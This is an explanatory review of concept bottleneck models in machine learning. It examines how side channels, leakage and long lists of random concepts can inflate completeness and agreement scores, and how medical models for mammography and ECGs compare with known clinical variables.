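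A linear predictor given the species-wide labels would name the right bird every time, so it would agree with a bottleneck model whenever that model was right, which is about 80% of the time for Koh and colleagues' joint version. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported only 29.4% agreement, so they probably used the noisy labels for individual photographs. If so, a good part of the missing 70% reflects disagreement between annotators and network about what a given photograph shows, so not all of it is information that has no name.

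Koh and colleagues also tried to read the bird concepts out of an ordinary network with a linear model, which got 9.3% of them wrong, almost three times the error of the bottleneck models. This affects any attempt to split a finished network. Ramaswamy and colleagues assume that a network's activations encode the concepts linearly, which may be only roughly true of ordinary networks.

### What a short vocabulary costs, and side channels

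Marcou and colleagues deleted concepts to see what happens when the vocabulary really is incomplete. They cut the list for birds from 112 concepts to 22, and the list for photographs of 50 kinds of animal from 85 to 9. The bottleneck in the table passes on only a yes or no for each concept, so it has little room to carry other information.

| Accuracy | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
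|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Yes-or-no bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Linear predictor with the true concept labels | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Bottleneck with a side channel | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

The yes-or-no bottleneck is within about a point of the ordinary network with the full lists, but trails it by 16.9 points on birds and 24.3 on animals with the short lists.

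These two gaps have different causes. On the animals, even a predictor given the true values of all nine concepts reaches only 76.2%, 16 points below the ordinary network, so the list leaves out information the network uses. The other 8 points come from errors in predicting the nine concepts. On the birds, a predictor given 22 true labels reaches 84.9%, well above the network. Here the bottleneck loses accuracy mainly because it predicts concepts wrongly, and a shorter list leaves fewer other concepts to make up for an error. (The species-wide labels also give the true-label predictor an unfair advantage, since a bird is labeled black-winged even when the photograph hides its wings.) An accuracy gap alone does not show whether the list is missing concepts or the model is predicting them wrongly.

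A side channel is a route by which unnamed information reaches the decision alongside the named concepts. It is often a list of extra numbers that the network computes from the input and that no label constrains. Other designs attach a list of numbers to each concept, or use the side channel to choose which of several learned rules to apply to the concepts. Marcou and colleagues added twenty yes-or-no variables as a side channel. Their model came within 0.7 points of the ordinary network on the nine-concept animals and outperformed it on the birds.

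When a model's predictions include an unnamed part, a person can no longer be sure what correcting a named concept will do. Koh and colleagues noted that when the input has a direct route to the output, nobody can change one concept in isolation, because information about it may also travel by that route. Marcou and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by modelling the statistical links between the named and unnamed variables, so that a correction to "black wing" also shifts the unnamed variables that usually go with black wings. They also trained the model to give the right answer after someone has corrected all the concepts.

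That extra training was necessary when the side channel was large. Without it, correcting more and more of the bird concepts left the accuracy of a model with 500 unnamed variables almost unchanged, which suggests that the model had largely stopped using those concepts. A user could not have detected this from the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Measuring how much a model relies on its side channel

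The Sidechannel Independence Score is a direct test. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, run the model twice on each case. In the default mode it works as usual. In the bottleneck mode, they replace the side channel's value with one that does not depend on the case, such as the average over the training data. The score is the share of cases in which the two outputs are the same:

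SIS = P[y(x) = ȳ(x)]

where y(x) is the output with the side channel working and ȳ(x) is the output with it switched off. It is an agreement figure, with the model compared to a reduced version of itself. Suppose a lender's model uses twelve named variables and ten unnamed numbers computed from the whole application. If switching off the ten numbers changes the decision for 200 of 1,000 applicants, the score is 80%, and those 200 people are the ones whose refusal or approval depended on something without a name.

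Unlike an accuracy gap, the score doesn't require finding the best predictor that uses only the vocabulary. It measures what this model relies on, which may be much more than it needs. Debot and Marra describe a model whose concepts contain everything relevant to the task, but whose last layer puts all its weight on a single side-channel number. Because that number is computed from the concepts, an information-based completeness score proposed by Havasi and colleagues would be perfect, but a person who inspected the last layer would see only that the decision depends on an unexplained number.

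The score measures only whether the terms a model combines have names. People often confuse this with whether anyone can follow how the model combines them. A model may use only named concepts but combine them in a neural network that nobody can follow. Another may use a simple weighted sum in which half of the terms have no name.

A side channel can also carry information that can be expressed with named concepts. For example, no weighted sum of two concepts can reproduce their XOR, so a model with a linear last layer will use the side channel to carry "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which add up to the XOR. The model's reliance on its side channel would look like unexplained judgment, even though the channel carries only combinations of the two named concepts.

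#### The margin of error

Since the score comes from a sample of cases, Debot and Marra suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average over independent cases can stray from its true value. With n cases,

P[ |estimate − true score| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

As an illustration, they say that an estimate of 60% from 1,000 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. The formula gives a wider one. For 95% confidence the right-hand side must equal 0.05, so

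ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.689 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

and the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. With a margin of 2 points, the right-hand side is 2·exp(−0.8), or about 0.90, so the inequality guarantees only that the chance of a larger error is below 90%. A 2-point margin would require about 4,600 cases. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious by design, but the usual normal approximation also gives a margin of about 3 points for 1,000 cases. The slip does not affect the definition of the score, but a lender who copied the example would be overconfident about its model.

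#### What the experiments found

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models had to predict whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive. The concepts were other labels, such as "blond hair" and "beard", which are not sufficient for this task. In the other dataset, each input is a pair of handwritten digits and the task is to give their sum. The concepts are the identities of the two digits, so they are sufficient.

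Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even for the digits and even when their designs were flexible enough to add two digits from the concepts alone. Nothing in training discouraged those flexible models from using a side channel, so they used it even though they didn't need it.

The remedy is to penalize any difference between the two modes' outputs during training. The penalty's strength is adjustable, so a user can choose how much accuracy to give up for less reliance on the side channel. With the penalty, the flexible designs added digits accurately and made almost no use of the side channel. On the same task, designs with a simple last layer were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel or independent of it but very inaccurate, as expected from the two-concept rule. The exception was a design that chooses among learned logic rules. After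 Debot and Marra supplied it with rules from a decision tree, it was nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence from the side channel.

On the photographs, the penalty could reduce accuracy only slightly. The most accurate model with a linear last layer reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the model's largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel numbers, while with it the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. Penalised models also responded more when someone corrected their concepts. Two other techniques for encouraging the use of concepts, one of which randomly blanks the side channel during training, improved the score by less.

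Two features of the method make the scores harder to compare. For models without the penalty, Debot and Marra switch the side channel off by inserting an average value, which the rest of the model may never have received in training. Models with the penalty instead learn a replacement value, so their better scores may come partly from a less disruptive way of switching the channel off. The score also has no baseline, so it can be high just because most applicants get the same decision with or without the side channel, even if the side channel determines most of the contested cases.

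### The accuracy gap in recent bottleneck models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so researchers have looked for other sources of concepts. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to list the features that matter for recognising each class and the things commonly seen around it. They removed phrases that were too similar to the class names and used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, to score how well each photograph matches each phrase.

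Their models were between 2.4 and 5.0 points less accurate than the ordinary networks on five image datasets. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, their model used 4,505 concepts and scored 71.95%, while the ordinary network scored 76.13%. To keep the explanations short, their model uses only 25 to 35 weights per class. An ordinary network with the same restriction scored 74.35%, so about 1.8 of the 4.2 points came from limiting the weights and 2.4 from using the concepts.

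By 2026 the gap had shrunk further in some models. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) extract recurring patterns from the activations of CLIP's image encoder. One language model describes the pictures that show each pattern most strongly, and another turns the descriptions into short phrases and rates them. The final model rebuilds each picture's activations as a weighted combination of a few phrases, then classifies the picture using only the rebuilt activations. Over eleven datasets it averaged 86.97%, against 87.38% for a classifier that used the original activations. The largest shortfall was 1.8 points, on skin tumours, which the researchers attribute to the general-purpose language model's poor handling of medical terms.

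Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, name the patterns only at the end. They start with a large pool of unnamed patterns and a conventional classifier that acts as the teacher. In each round they find the cases where the bottleneck matches the teacher least well, look at the parts of those inputs that the teacher uses and the bottleneck ignores, and add the pattern that best makes up the difference. On six image datasets, the bottleneck needed an average of 145 patterns and was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. On two text datasets, it needed 94 and 100 patterns and came within 0.2 points of the teacher's accuracy.

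| Model | Who named the concepts | Accuracy gap to an ordinary classifier, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Marcou and colleagues, yes-or-no bottleneck, full lists | People | −1.0 (birds), 0.6 (animals) |
| Marcou and colleagues, yes-or-no bottleneck, short lists | People | 16.9 (birds), 24.3 (animals) |
| Marcou and colleagues, short lists with a side channel | People, for the named part only | −3.4 (birds), 0.7 (animals) |
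| Gong and colleagues | Language models, before training the classifier | 0.4 on average |
| Stammer and colleagues | An automated program, after choosing the patterns | 0.4 on average |

A negative figure means the bottleneck was more accurate than the ordinary classifier. The comparison depends heavily on how accurate that classifier is. Marcou and colleagues' ordinary classifier recognised 68.6% of the birds, while the one Koh and colleagues used six years earlier recognised 82.5% from the same collection. A weaker classifier is easier to match, so these results do not show that using concepts no longer reduces accuracy on birds.

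The two smallest gaps without a side channel also belong to concepts whose names nobody has fully checked. In Gong and colleagues' model, one of the leading reasons for recognising a Tibetan terrier is "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", an odd description of that dog. When 39 volunteers rated explanations for visibility, accuracy and relevance, the full method did better than the alternatives. As with the film-review concepts, good ratings do not show that the names alone would lead to the same decisions.

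For text, Stammer and colleagues test the names more directly. One language model describes a pattern from the documents where it is strongest, and a second uses only that description to predict how strongly the pattern will appear in other documents. The correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.47 on news articles and 0.53 on medical abstracts, so the descriptions captured only about a quarter of the variation in the patterns. Someone with only the names would have much less information than the bottleneck contains, even though the bottleneck is almost as accurate as its teacher. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the proposed names, which is at least feasible for a hundred patterns.

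## How a score can be high when the concepts explain little

Some of the bottleneck models described above come within half a point of an ordinary classifier, but this doesn't show that their concepts account for nearly everything the classifier learned. These models pass numbers to their last layer, and a number labelled "steady income" can carry information unrelated to income. A long enough list of numbers can also carry almost everything in the activations, whatever names people give them.

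### Information under the wrong name

Most bottleneck models represent a concept as a probability, which can carry information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a lender's model reads bank statements and estimates whether applicants have a steady income. In an invented group of 100 applicants who all do, the model gives 0.95 to the 50 who receive a salary and 0.73 to the 50 who freelance, because freelance payments look less regular. Later, 45 of the salaried applicants and 20 of the freelancers repay. Someone who knows only that all 100 have a steady income does best by predicting that everyone will repay, and is right 65 times. Someone who sees the probabilities can predict repayment for applicants at 0.95 and default for those at 0.73, and is right 45 + 30 = 75 times. The ten extra correct predictions come from the difference between salaried and freelance work, which is not on the list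 of concepts.

This is leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of it. Write C_i for the true yes-or-no value of concept i, Ĉ_i for the value the model passes on, and Y for the label. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Leakage between concepts means that the value for one concept reveals more about another than the true answer would:

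I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

Leakage about the label means that the value reveals more about the outcome than the true answer would:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

In the lender's group, "steady income: yes" applies to everyone, so it gives 0 bits of information about repayment, while the model's number gives about 0.21 bits. If "salaried" were also on the list, information would leak between concepts too, because the number shows exactly who has a salary.

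*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can do better than guessing even when the true values of its concepts are no help with the task. The task was to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, and the only two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five, so the true answer to both questions was always "no" and a predictor given only those answers could only guess. They trained the part that predicts the concepts before the part that predicts odd or even, so training did not reward the first part for carrying extra information. The model was still right 69% of the time.

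A concept's probability depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". A seven and a zero are both not fours, but they lie at different distances from that boundary. The two concept values followed fairly closely the direction along which the pictures differ most, and that direction alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones 86% of the time.

Leakage can grow when the concept predictor and the label predictor are trained together. Mahinpei and colleagues generated cases from three independent quantities and labeled each case "yes" if at least two were positive. The concepts covered only two of the three quantities. A predictor given the true values of these two concepts can be right at most 75% of the time, because they determine the label when they agree, and the predictor has only a 50% chance of being right when they don't. (Mahinpei and colleagues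 give the limit as about 83%, but their own predictor reached 75%.) A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept values had come to carry information about the third quantity.

The amount of leakage also depends on engineering details. In another artificial task, accuracy was 74.5% with three true concept labels and 95.9% with the model's graded values. It fell to 89.5% when the researchers compressed the same kind of values into the range from 0 to 1. The concepts and the task did not change, so neither 95.9% nor 89.5% can measure how much those concepts explain.

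### Enough concepts of any kind

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts with no intended meaning. Using pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, they defined each concept by giving every pixel a random weight, adding up the weighted pixels and checking whether the total fell below a random threshold. One network learned to predict the yes-or-no answers from the picture, and another learned to tell odd from even using the first network's graded outputs. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the true yes-or-no answers. A similar network working directly from the pixels scored 99%. The completeness scores below follow from the predictors' accuracies, with a baseline of 50%.

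| Random concepts | Accuracy, yes/no answers | Accuracy, graded values | Completeness score, yes/no | Completeness score, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 0.58 | 0.87 |

A researcher who measured a score of 0.87 for a list of a hundred plausible phrases might well conclude that people could understand most of the model's judgment.

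These concepts may be slightly more meaningful than they sound. All the random weights lay between 0 and 1, so each concept roughly tests whether the picture contains less than a certain amount of ink. Zeros and sixes usually take more ink than ones and sevens, which probably explains why the yes/no answers help at all and why they level off at 78%. Ink less easily explains the 14 points that the graded values add. Either way, a reader who saw a score of 0.87 would not expect the concepts to be a hundred thresholds on ink.

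Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain why having many concepts is enough for a high score. They study models that leave a trained network unchanged, turn its activations into concept values with weighted sums (a projection), and train a new last layer on those values. They argue that with enough values, the last layer can recover the original activations and then do what the network did before.

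Suppose a network has 512 activations that all depend on just two underlying quantities, z₁ and z₂. Two sums of the activations with random weights might come out as 3z₁ + z₂ = 11 and z₁ − 2z₂ = −1. Neither sum means anything, but together they determine that z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 2, and from those two values one can compute all 512 activations.

The general version rests on three assumptions:

- The activations a lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, so that a = Uz, where z holds the m underlying quantities and U is a fixed table of weights.
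- The network's original last layer is linear: it multiplies the activations by weights W and converts the results to probabilities with a function called softmax.
- The concept values are c = σ(Pa), where P holds random weights for K concepts, K is at least m, and σ is a function that one can undo.

Under these conditions, the following last layer reproduces the network's output exactly, for every input:

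h(c) = softmax(W · U(PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c))

Reading from the right, σ⁻¹ undoes the last step of computing the concept values, (PU)⁺ solves the K equations for the m underlying quantities, U turns those into activations, and W is the original last layer. The concepts in P don't need to mean anything as long as K is at least m, and m can be far smaller than the number of activations.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface, not in a flat subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on an existing theorem that random projections preserve distances on such a surface. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only logarithmically with the number of activations. A last layer would have to be flexible enough to undo the curvature, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find one that does.

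Their experiments suggest that training gets close. They put fixed random projections on networks for four image collections: the bird photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object), and Elements, a synthetic set of coloured shapes. They trained only a linear last layer on top. On all four, accuracy climbed towards the ordinary network's as the number of random concepts rose, and a separate decoder reconstructed the activations with less error. The paper plots the results without giving percentages, but the curves show that models with meaningful concepts, including the label-free method of Oikarinen and colleagues, did only slightly better than the same number of random projections.

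### Concept values that do not track their concepts

A model's accuracy can be nearly the same whether or not its concept values match their names. The Elements dataset is useful here because its makers know which concepts each picture contains. Every object has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as "red striped square". Schmalwasser and colleagues started from a network trained on pictures of several objects and built bottleneck models to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes. They then replaced the trained last layer with the rule that gives the right class when the concepts are right.

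| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts correct on the task's pictures | Classes correct, trained last layer | Classes correct, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture as the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, but on abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Same kind of picture, a random 25% of labels wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
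| Labels from DINOv3, another image network | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every trained last layer scores at least 99%, so accuracy can't distinguish a model that recognises stripes from one that doesn't. The 85% in the bottom row doesn't help either, because most concepts are absent from any one picture, and a detector that nearly always outputs "no" is usually right. However, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO, which was trained on natural photographs, struggled to detect these concepts in drawings of geometric shapes.

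The abstract patterns illustrate covariate shift, where the examples that teach a concept look different from the cases to which the model applies it. The model recognised its concepts 98% of the time in the patterns themselves. To estimate the shift, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart from their activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance is

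d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it never errs. In Elements, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy that concept predictions lost between one set and the other. In a test with the bird photographs and Broden, a general collection of labelled pictures, the correlation was above 0.85, though with only two collections it can't carry much weight. The measure is useful in practice because it requires no concept labels for the task's own pictures.

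Label error is different, and its size matters less than its pattern. Randomly wrong labels mostly cancel out in training, which is why the model with 25% wrong labels still got 98% of concepts right. The damage comes from errors that go together with something in the activations, such as an automatic labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that wrong labels leave the learned concept unchanged if the errors, averaged over all cases, have no relation to any of the activations:

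E[(c̃_k(x) − c*_k(x)) · f_j(x)] = 0

Here c̃_k is the automatic label for concept k, c*_k is the true one, and f_j is the j-th activation. The paper therefore recommends measuring both the size of the errors and their correlation with the activations. The correlation is a poor guide by itself. Grounding DINO had the lowest correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), which would make it the preferred labeller, but the model trained on its labels scored 4% under the correct rule. That model also used a different training method from the other two, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the labels.

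### Controls

The simplest safeguard is to repeat the measurement with the same number of random concepts and use their accuracy as the baseline. If twelve random weighted sums of the figures in a loan file were right 70% of the time, the twelve named variables at 78% would recover (78 − 70) / (85 − 70), or 53%, instead of 80%. This corrects for the number of concepts but not for leakage, because a trained concept value may leak more about the label than a random one does. The correction can also be too harsh, because with enough concepts, random ones approach the model's own accuracy, and a perfectly accurate vocabulary then gets almost no credit.

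Restricting concepts to yes or no prevents much of the leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts still reached 78% under that restriction. Eight yes/no answers have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, so a long list of concepts leaves plenty of room for leakage. The answers may also be systematically wrong. For example, a "boat" detector that responds to water passes on information about water. The restriction also discards legitimate information when a concept comes in degrees, as when a lender replaces an applicant's income with "high" or "low".

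The yes/no restriction also provides a test that requires no true labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task where models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. They replaced each graded concept value with the model's own answer, "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below, so no answer changed. When the concepts were those in the rule that determines a robot's type, correcting the model's mistakes helped more than replacing its graded values with its own answers. When a program had labelled or chosen the concepts, accuracy fell by about as much with the model's own answers as with the true ones. A label-free bottleneck model with concepts labelled by CLIP was 71.9% accurate, and correcting every concept reduced that to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that such models depend on leakage.

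Part of that drop could come from the last layer handling a bare 0 or 1 badly, because it had learned from values such as 0.73. Training a new last layer on the yes/no answers, as Mahinpei and colleagues did for their comparison, would separate the two explanations.

Capping the number of concepts per decision makes it harder to reach a high score just by using many concepts. VLG-CBM, a method for training bottleneck models with the help of an object detector, includes a measure called the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. Schmalwasser and colleagues' construction generally uses every random value for every class, so a cap of five would block it. But the model chooses a class by comparing the scores of all the classes, so with 200 species and five concepts for each, up to 1,000 weights can still affect the result.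 A cap also doesn't prevent a few values from leaking a lot of information. Two concepts were enough for 69% on the odd-or-even task and for over 90% on the task with three quantities.

Limiting the decoder may not stop random concepts from scoring well. In Schmalwasser and colleagues' experiments, the last layer was linear, with a penalty that pushed weights towards zero, and random concepts still scored close to named ones. When the activations lie in a flat subspace, a linear decoder can undo a random projection, apart from σ. A more flexible decoder, like the two-layer map that Yeh and colleagues trained for their completeness score, can also do this when the activations lie on a curved surface. If the decoder is too simple, though, it will miss combinations of concepts such as XOR, and the score will understate what the concepts explain.

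The remaining option is to test directly whether each concept value tracks its concept, by comparing it with human labels on the task's own cases. This would have caught most of the failures in the Elements table, provided the comparison used a sensible baseline for rare concepts. It can't rule out leakage, however. The model in the top row had every concept right, but its trained last layer still scored 0.56 on a published leakage measure, where 0 means none. Comparing a learned concept's direction in the activations with a reference direction can have the opposite problem and make accurate concepts look wrong. For the model with 25% wrong labels, the average similarity was only 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical, although the model identified 98% of concepts correctly. The correct-rule test is more informative than any of these, but it requires a known rule, which nobody has for loan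 defaults.

No single control addresses both problems, so the most convincing measurement would combine yes/no answers that people have checked, a last layer fitted to those answers, a short list of concepts, and a random list of the same length for comparison.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. He doubts that people will accept a less accurate model for the sake of interpretability, so a model with an incomplete list has to get the missing information, I(Y;X|C), from somewhere. He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The leaked part R of the concept values must contain what the concepts lack, so that

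I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

and the information about each concept must sit in a part of the model that changes when a person corrects that concept. He calls these conditions sufficiency and localisation. To encourage them, he adds a training penalty with the same aim as Marcou and colleagues' extra training, that the model should be right once someone has corrected all its concepts.

He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A bottleneck model that had learned its last layer from the true concepts, and so had little leakage, was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concepts, trained with the penalty, was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the concepts about as well. As with Marcou and colleagues' model, corrections helped much more with the penalty than without it. On average, the two models had 4.3 of their five largest weights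 for each species in common, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Two low-leakage models trained from different random starts had 4.5 in common.

These results are good evidence that a model with leakage can still be correctable. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence that the two models reason alike, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The 26-point difference in accuracy shows that the small weights matter a great deal.

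Later work by Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, narrows the claim. They prove that correcting a concept can increase squared error without limit, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Suppose a lender's model often fails to recognise a freelancer's steady income, and has learned to add something back for freelancers through its unnamed numbers. If a loan officer corrects "steady income" to "yes", the model counts the same fact twice. Verghese and colleagues also found that the penalty, which concerns only the case where every concept is correct, did not reliably prevent harm when people corrected only a few, as a loan officer would in practice. Adding a second penalty, for corrections that increase the error along the way, greatly reduced the problem.

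Unnamed information doesn't always make up for a missing concept either. In one version of the robot task, the list covered only six of ten kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had one of the others. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three designs that pass extra information from the image to the decision. Even with every listed concept corrected, none was more accurate than an ordinary network. One had encoded the missing foot shapes, but its last layer, trained on the familiar feet, couldn't use them in that form.

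The sufficiency condition requires the leaked part to supply whatever the concepts lack, so a model that meets it perfectly will have a completeness score near 1 whether it has a hundred concepts, three, or three that are irrelevant to the task. Better training can't make the score a good measure of the explained share, because the score depends less on the vocabulary as the leakage works better. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a concept model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions, and defends the explanations as useful but partial, but the score is supposed to measure how partial they are.

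Localisation helps with this. If the named and unnamed parts occupy separate places in the model, a researcher can report accuracy with and without the unnamed part, or count how many decisions change when it is switched off, as Debot and Marra's score does. The bird experiment allows a rough calculation. With 200 species, guessing is right about 0.5% of the time, so the low-leakage model recovers (47.6 − 0.5) / (73.3 − 0.5), or about 65%, of the above-chance accuracy of the model with unnamed numbers. Some of the remaining 35% probably comes from mistakes in reading the 22 concepts off the photographs, as it did with Marcou and colleagues' short list of bird concepts. When a single number such as 0.73 holds both the concept and the leak, the researcher can't separate them and has to go back to yes-or-no values.

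## Medical models compared with known clinical variables

In medicine, the relevant variables, such as the width of a wave on a heart trace or a family history of breast cancer, often come from sources other than the model, so comparing the model with them avoids leakage. But researchers make this comparison in several ways that measure different things, and none of them shows by itself whether the unexplained part of the model's judgment is medically meaningful.

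### Three designs

An accuracy comparison measures the gap between the deep model (a neural network with many layers) and a predictor of the patient's outcome that uses only the clinical variables. It shows how well the variables predict the outcome, but not whether the model relies on them.

An output regression ignores the outcome and predicts the model's score from the variables. The result is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the variables account for:

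R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

Here s is the model's score for a patient, ŝ is the score predicted from the variables, and s̄ is the average score. This is the equivalent of agreement for models that output a number instead of a yes or no.

An added-value test puts the variables and the model's score into the same predictor of the outcome. For an outcome with probability p, a common form is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·z + c·s

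where z is the clinical variables. If c is clearly different from zero, or if accuracy rises when s is included, the score contains information about the outcome that this predictor couldn't get from the variables.

An invented example shows how the three can differ. Suppose a heart model's score is s = 0.8z + 0.6u, where z is a named measurement and u is a pattern nobody has named. The two are independent, each with variance 1. The outcome y is the severity of a disease, which may or may not be related to u.

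| What u is | Outcome explained by z | Outcome explained by the score | Outcome explained by both | R² of the score on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sign of disease: y = 0.8z + 0.6u + noise with variance 1 | 32% | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| Irrelevant: y = 0.8z + noise with variance 1.36 | 32% | 20% | 32% | 64% |

The output regression gives 64% in both rows, so it doesn't distinguish a useful pattern from a useless one, whereas the other two designs do. But suppose u is a faint texture left by one scanner, and the hospital sends its sickest patients to that scanner. Data from that hospital would then look like the first row, and data from elsewhere like the second. The texture would appear to be a sign of disease under all three designs until somebody tested the model in another hospital.

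### Breast cancer risk

Researchers usually compare models that predict breast cancer from mammograms with clinical risk calculators such as Tyrer-Cuzick, which uses risk factors that doctors already know. They often measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the disease than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, so 0.5 is the baseline for a completeness score.

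The review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes an experiment by Yala and colleagues that compared accuracy and tested for added value. They trained a network on 71,689 images from 31,806 patients to predict cancer within five years, and tested it on 8,869 images from 3,978 patients.

| Predictor | AUC | Share of the network's above-chance AUC |
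|---|---|---|
| Tyrer-Cuzick | 0.62 | 67% |
| Regression on standard clinical risk factors | 0.67 | 94% |
| Network, images only | 0.68 | 100% |
| Network and risk factors together | 0.70 | 111% |

Known risk factors recover 67% or 94% of the network's performance, depending on who fitted the model that uses them. A ready-made calculator such as Tyrer-Cuzick is a poor substitute for the best predictor one could build from clinical variables, so a study that compares a new network only with Tyrer-Cuzick will tend to overstate the network's advantage over those variables.

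The 94% is misleading in the opposite direction, because it makes the network look as if it added little to the risk factors. Adding the network to the risk factors raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.70, and adding the risk factors to the network raised it from 0.68 to 0.70. The two predictors seem to have been about equally accurate for partly different reasons, since a mammogram shows the breast tissue and a family history records facts such as whether the patient's mother had cancer. The review gives no margins of error, though, and differences this small could be due to chance. An accuracy comparison measures what a network detects beyond the named variables only if the variables describe the same input.

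*Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*, a 2024 study, trained a model on 36,995 examinations from 21,438 women. The model reached an AUC of 0.90 for cancer within one year and between 0.78 and 0.84 for longer periods, compared with 0.57 for Tyrer-Cuzick and 0.52 for Gail, two clinical risk calculators. Many cancers diagnosed within a year were probably already visible on the mammogram, and a radiologist might have been able to point to them. A good part of this large gap may therefore come from findings that people can name but that the calculators don't take as inputs.

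Mirai, a successor to Yala and colleagues' network, takes all four views from a routine screening and predicts risk for each of the next five years. One of its stages predicts the patient's risk factors from the images. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison by Arasu and colleagues in which Mirai had a five-year AUC of 0.67 and Tyrer-Cuzick had 0.61. Three models trained only to detect existing cancers scored between 0.63 and 0.65, or 76% to 88% of Mirai's above-chance AUC. This suggests that much of Mirai's advantage could have a short description, such as "something already looks suspicious". The comparison does not establish this, because the detection models are also networks and might rank different women as high-risk. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* notes that it is unclear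 why Mirai appears to perform well.

### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each heartbeat produces a sequence of waves, labelled P, Q, R, S and T, and cardiologists have named and measured their features for more than a century. These features come from the same trace that the network takes as input, so they suit this kind of comparison much better than breast cancer risk factors do.

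Attia, Lerman and Friedman (2021), in *Deep neural networks learn by using human-selected electrocardiogram features and novel features*, ran an output regression on two networks that estimate a patient's age and sex from an ECG, neither of which people can do from the trace. They used 100,000 ECGs from the Mayo Clinic and a "vocabulary" of 245 measurements that the clinic's ECG software extracts from each, such as the heights, widths and areas of the waves. On half of the ECGs, they fitted two surrogates to each network's output: a weighted sum of the measurements and a small neural network that could combine them more flexibly. They calculated R² on the other half.

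| Network | Weighted sum | Small neural network | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 57.1% | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| Sex | 49.4% | 68.5% | 31.5% |

The paper's discussion swaps the 70.2% and 68.5% figures. Combining the known measurements flexibly instead of in a weighted sum adds 13 points for age and 19 for sex, so part of what looks unexplained with a weighted sum is the model using those measurements in a more complicated way.

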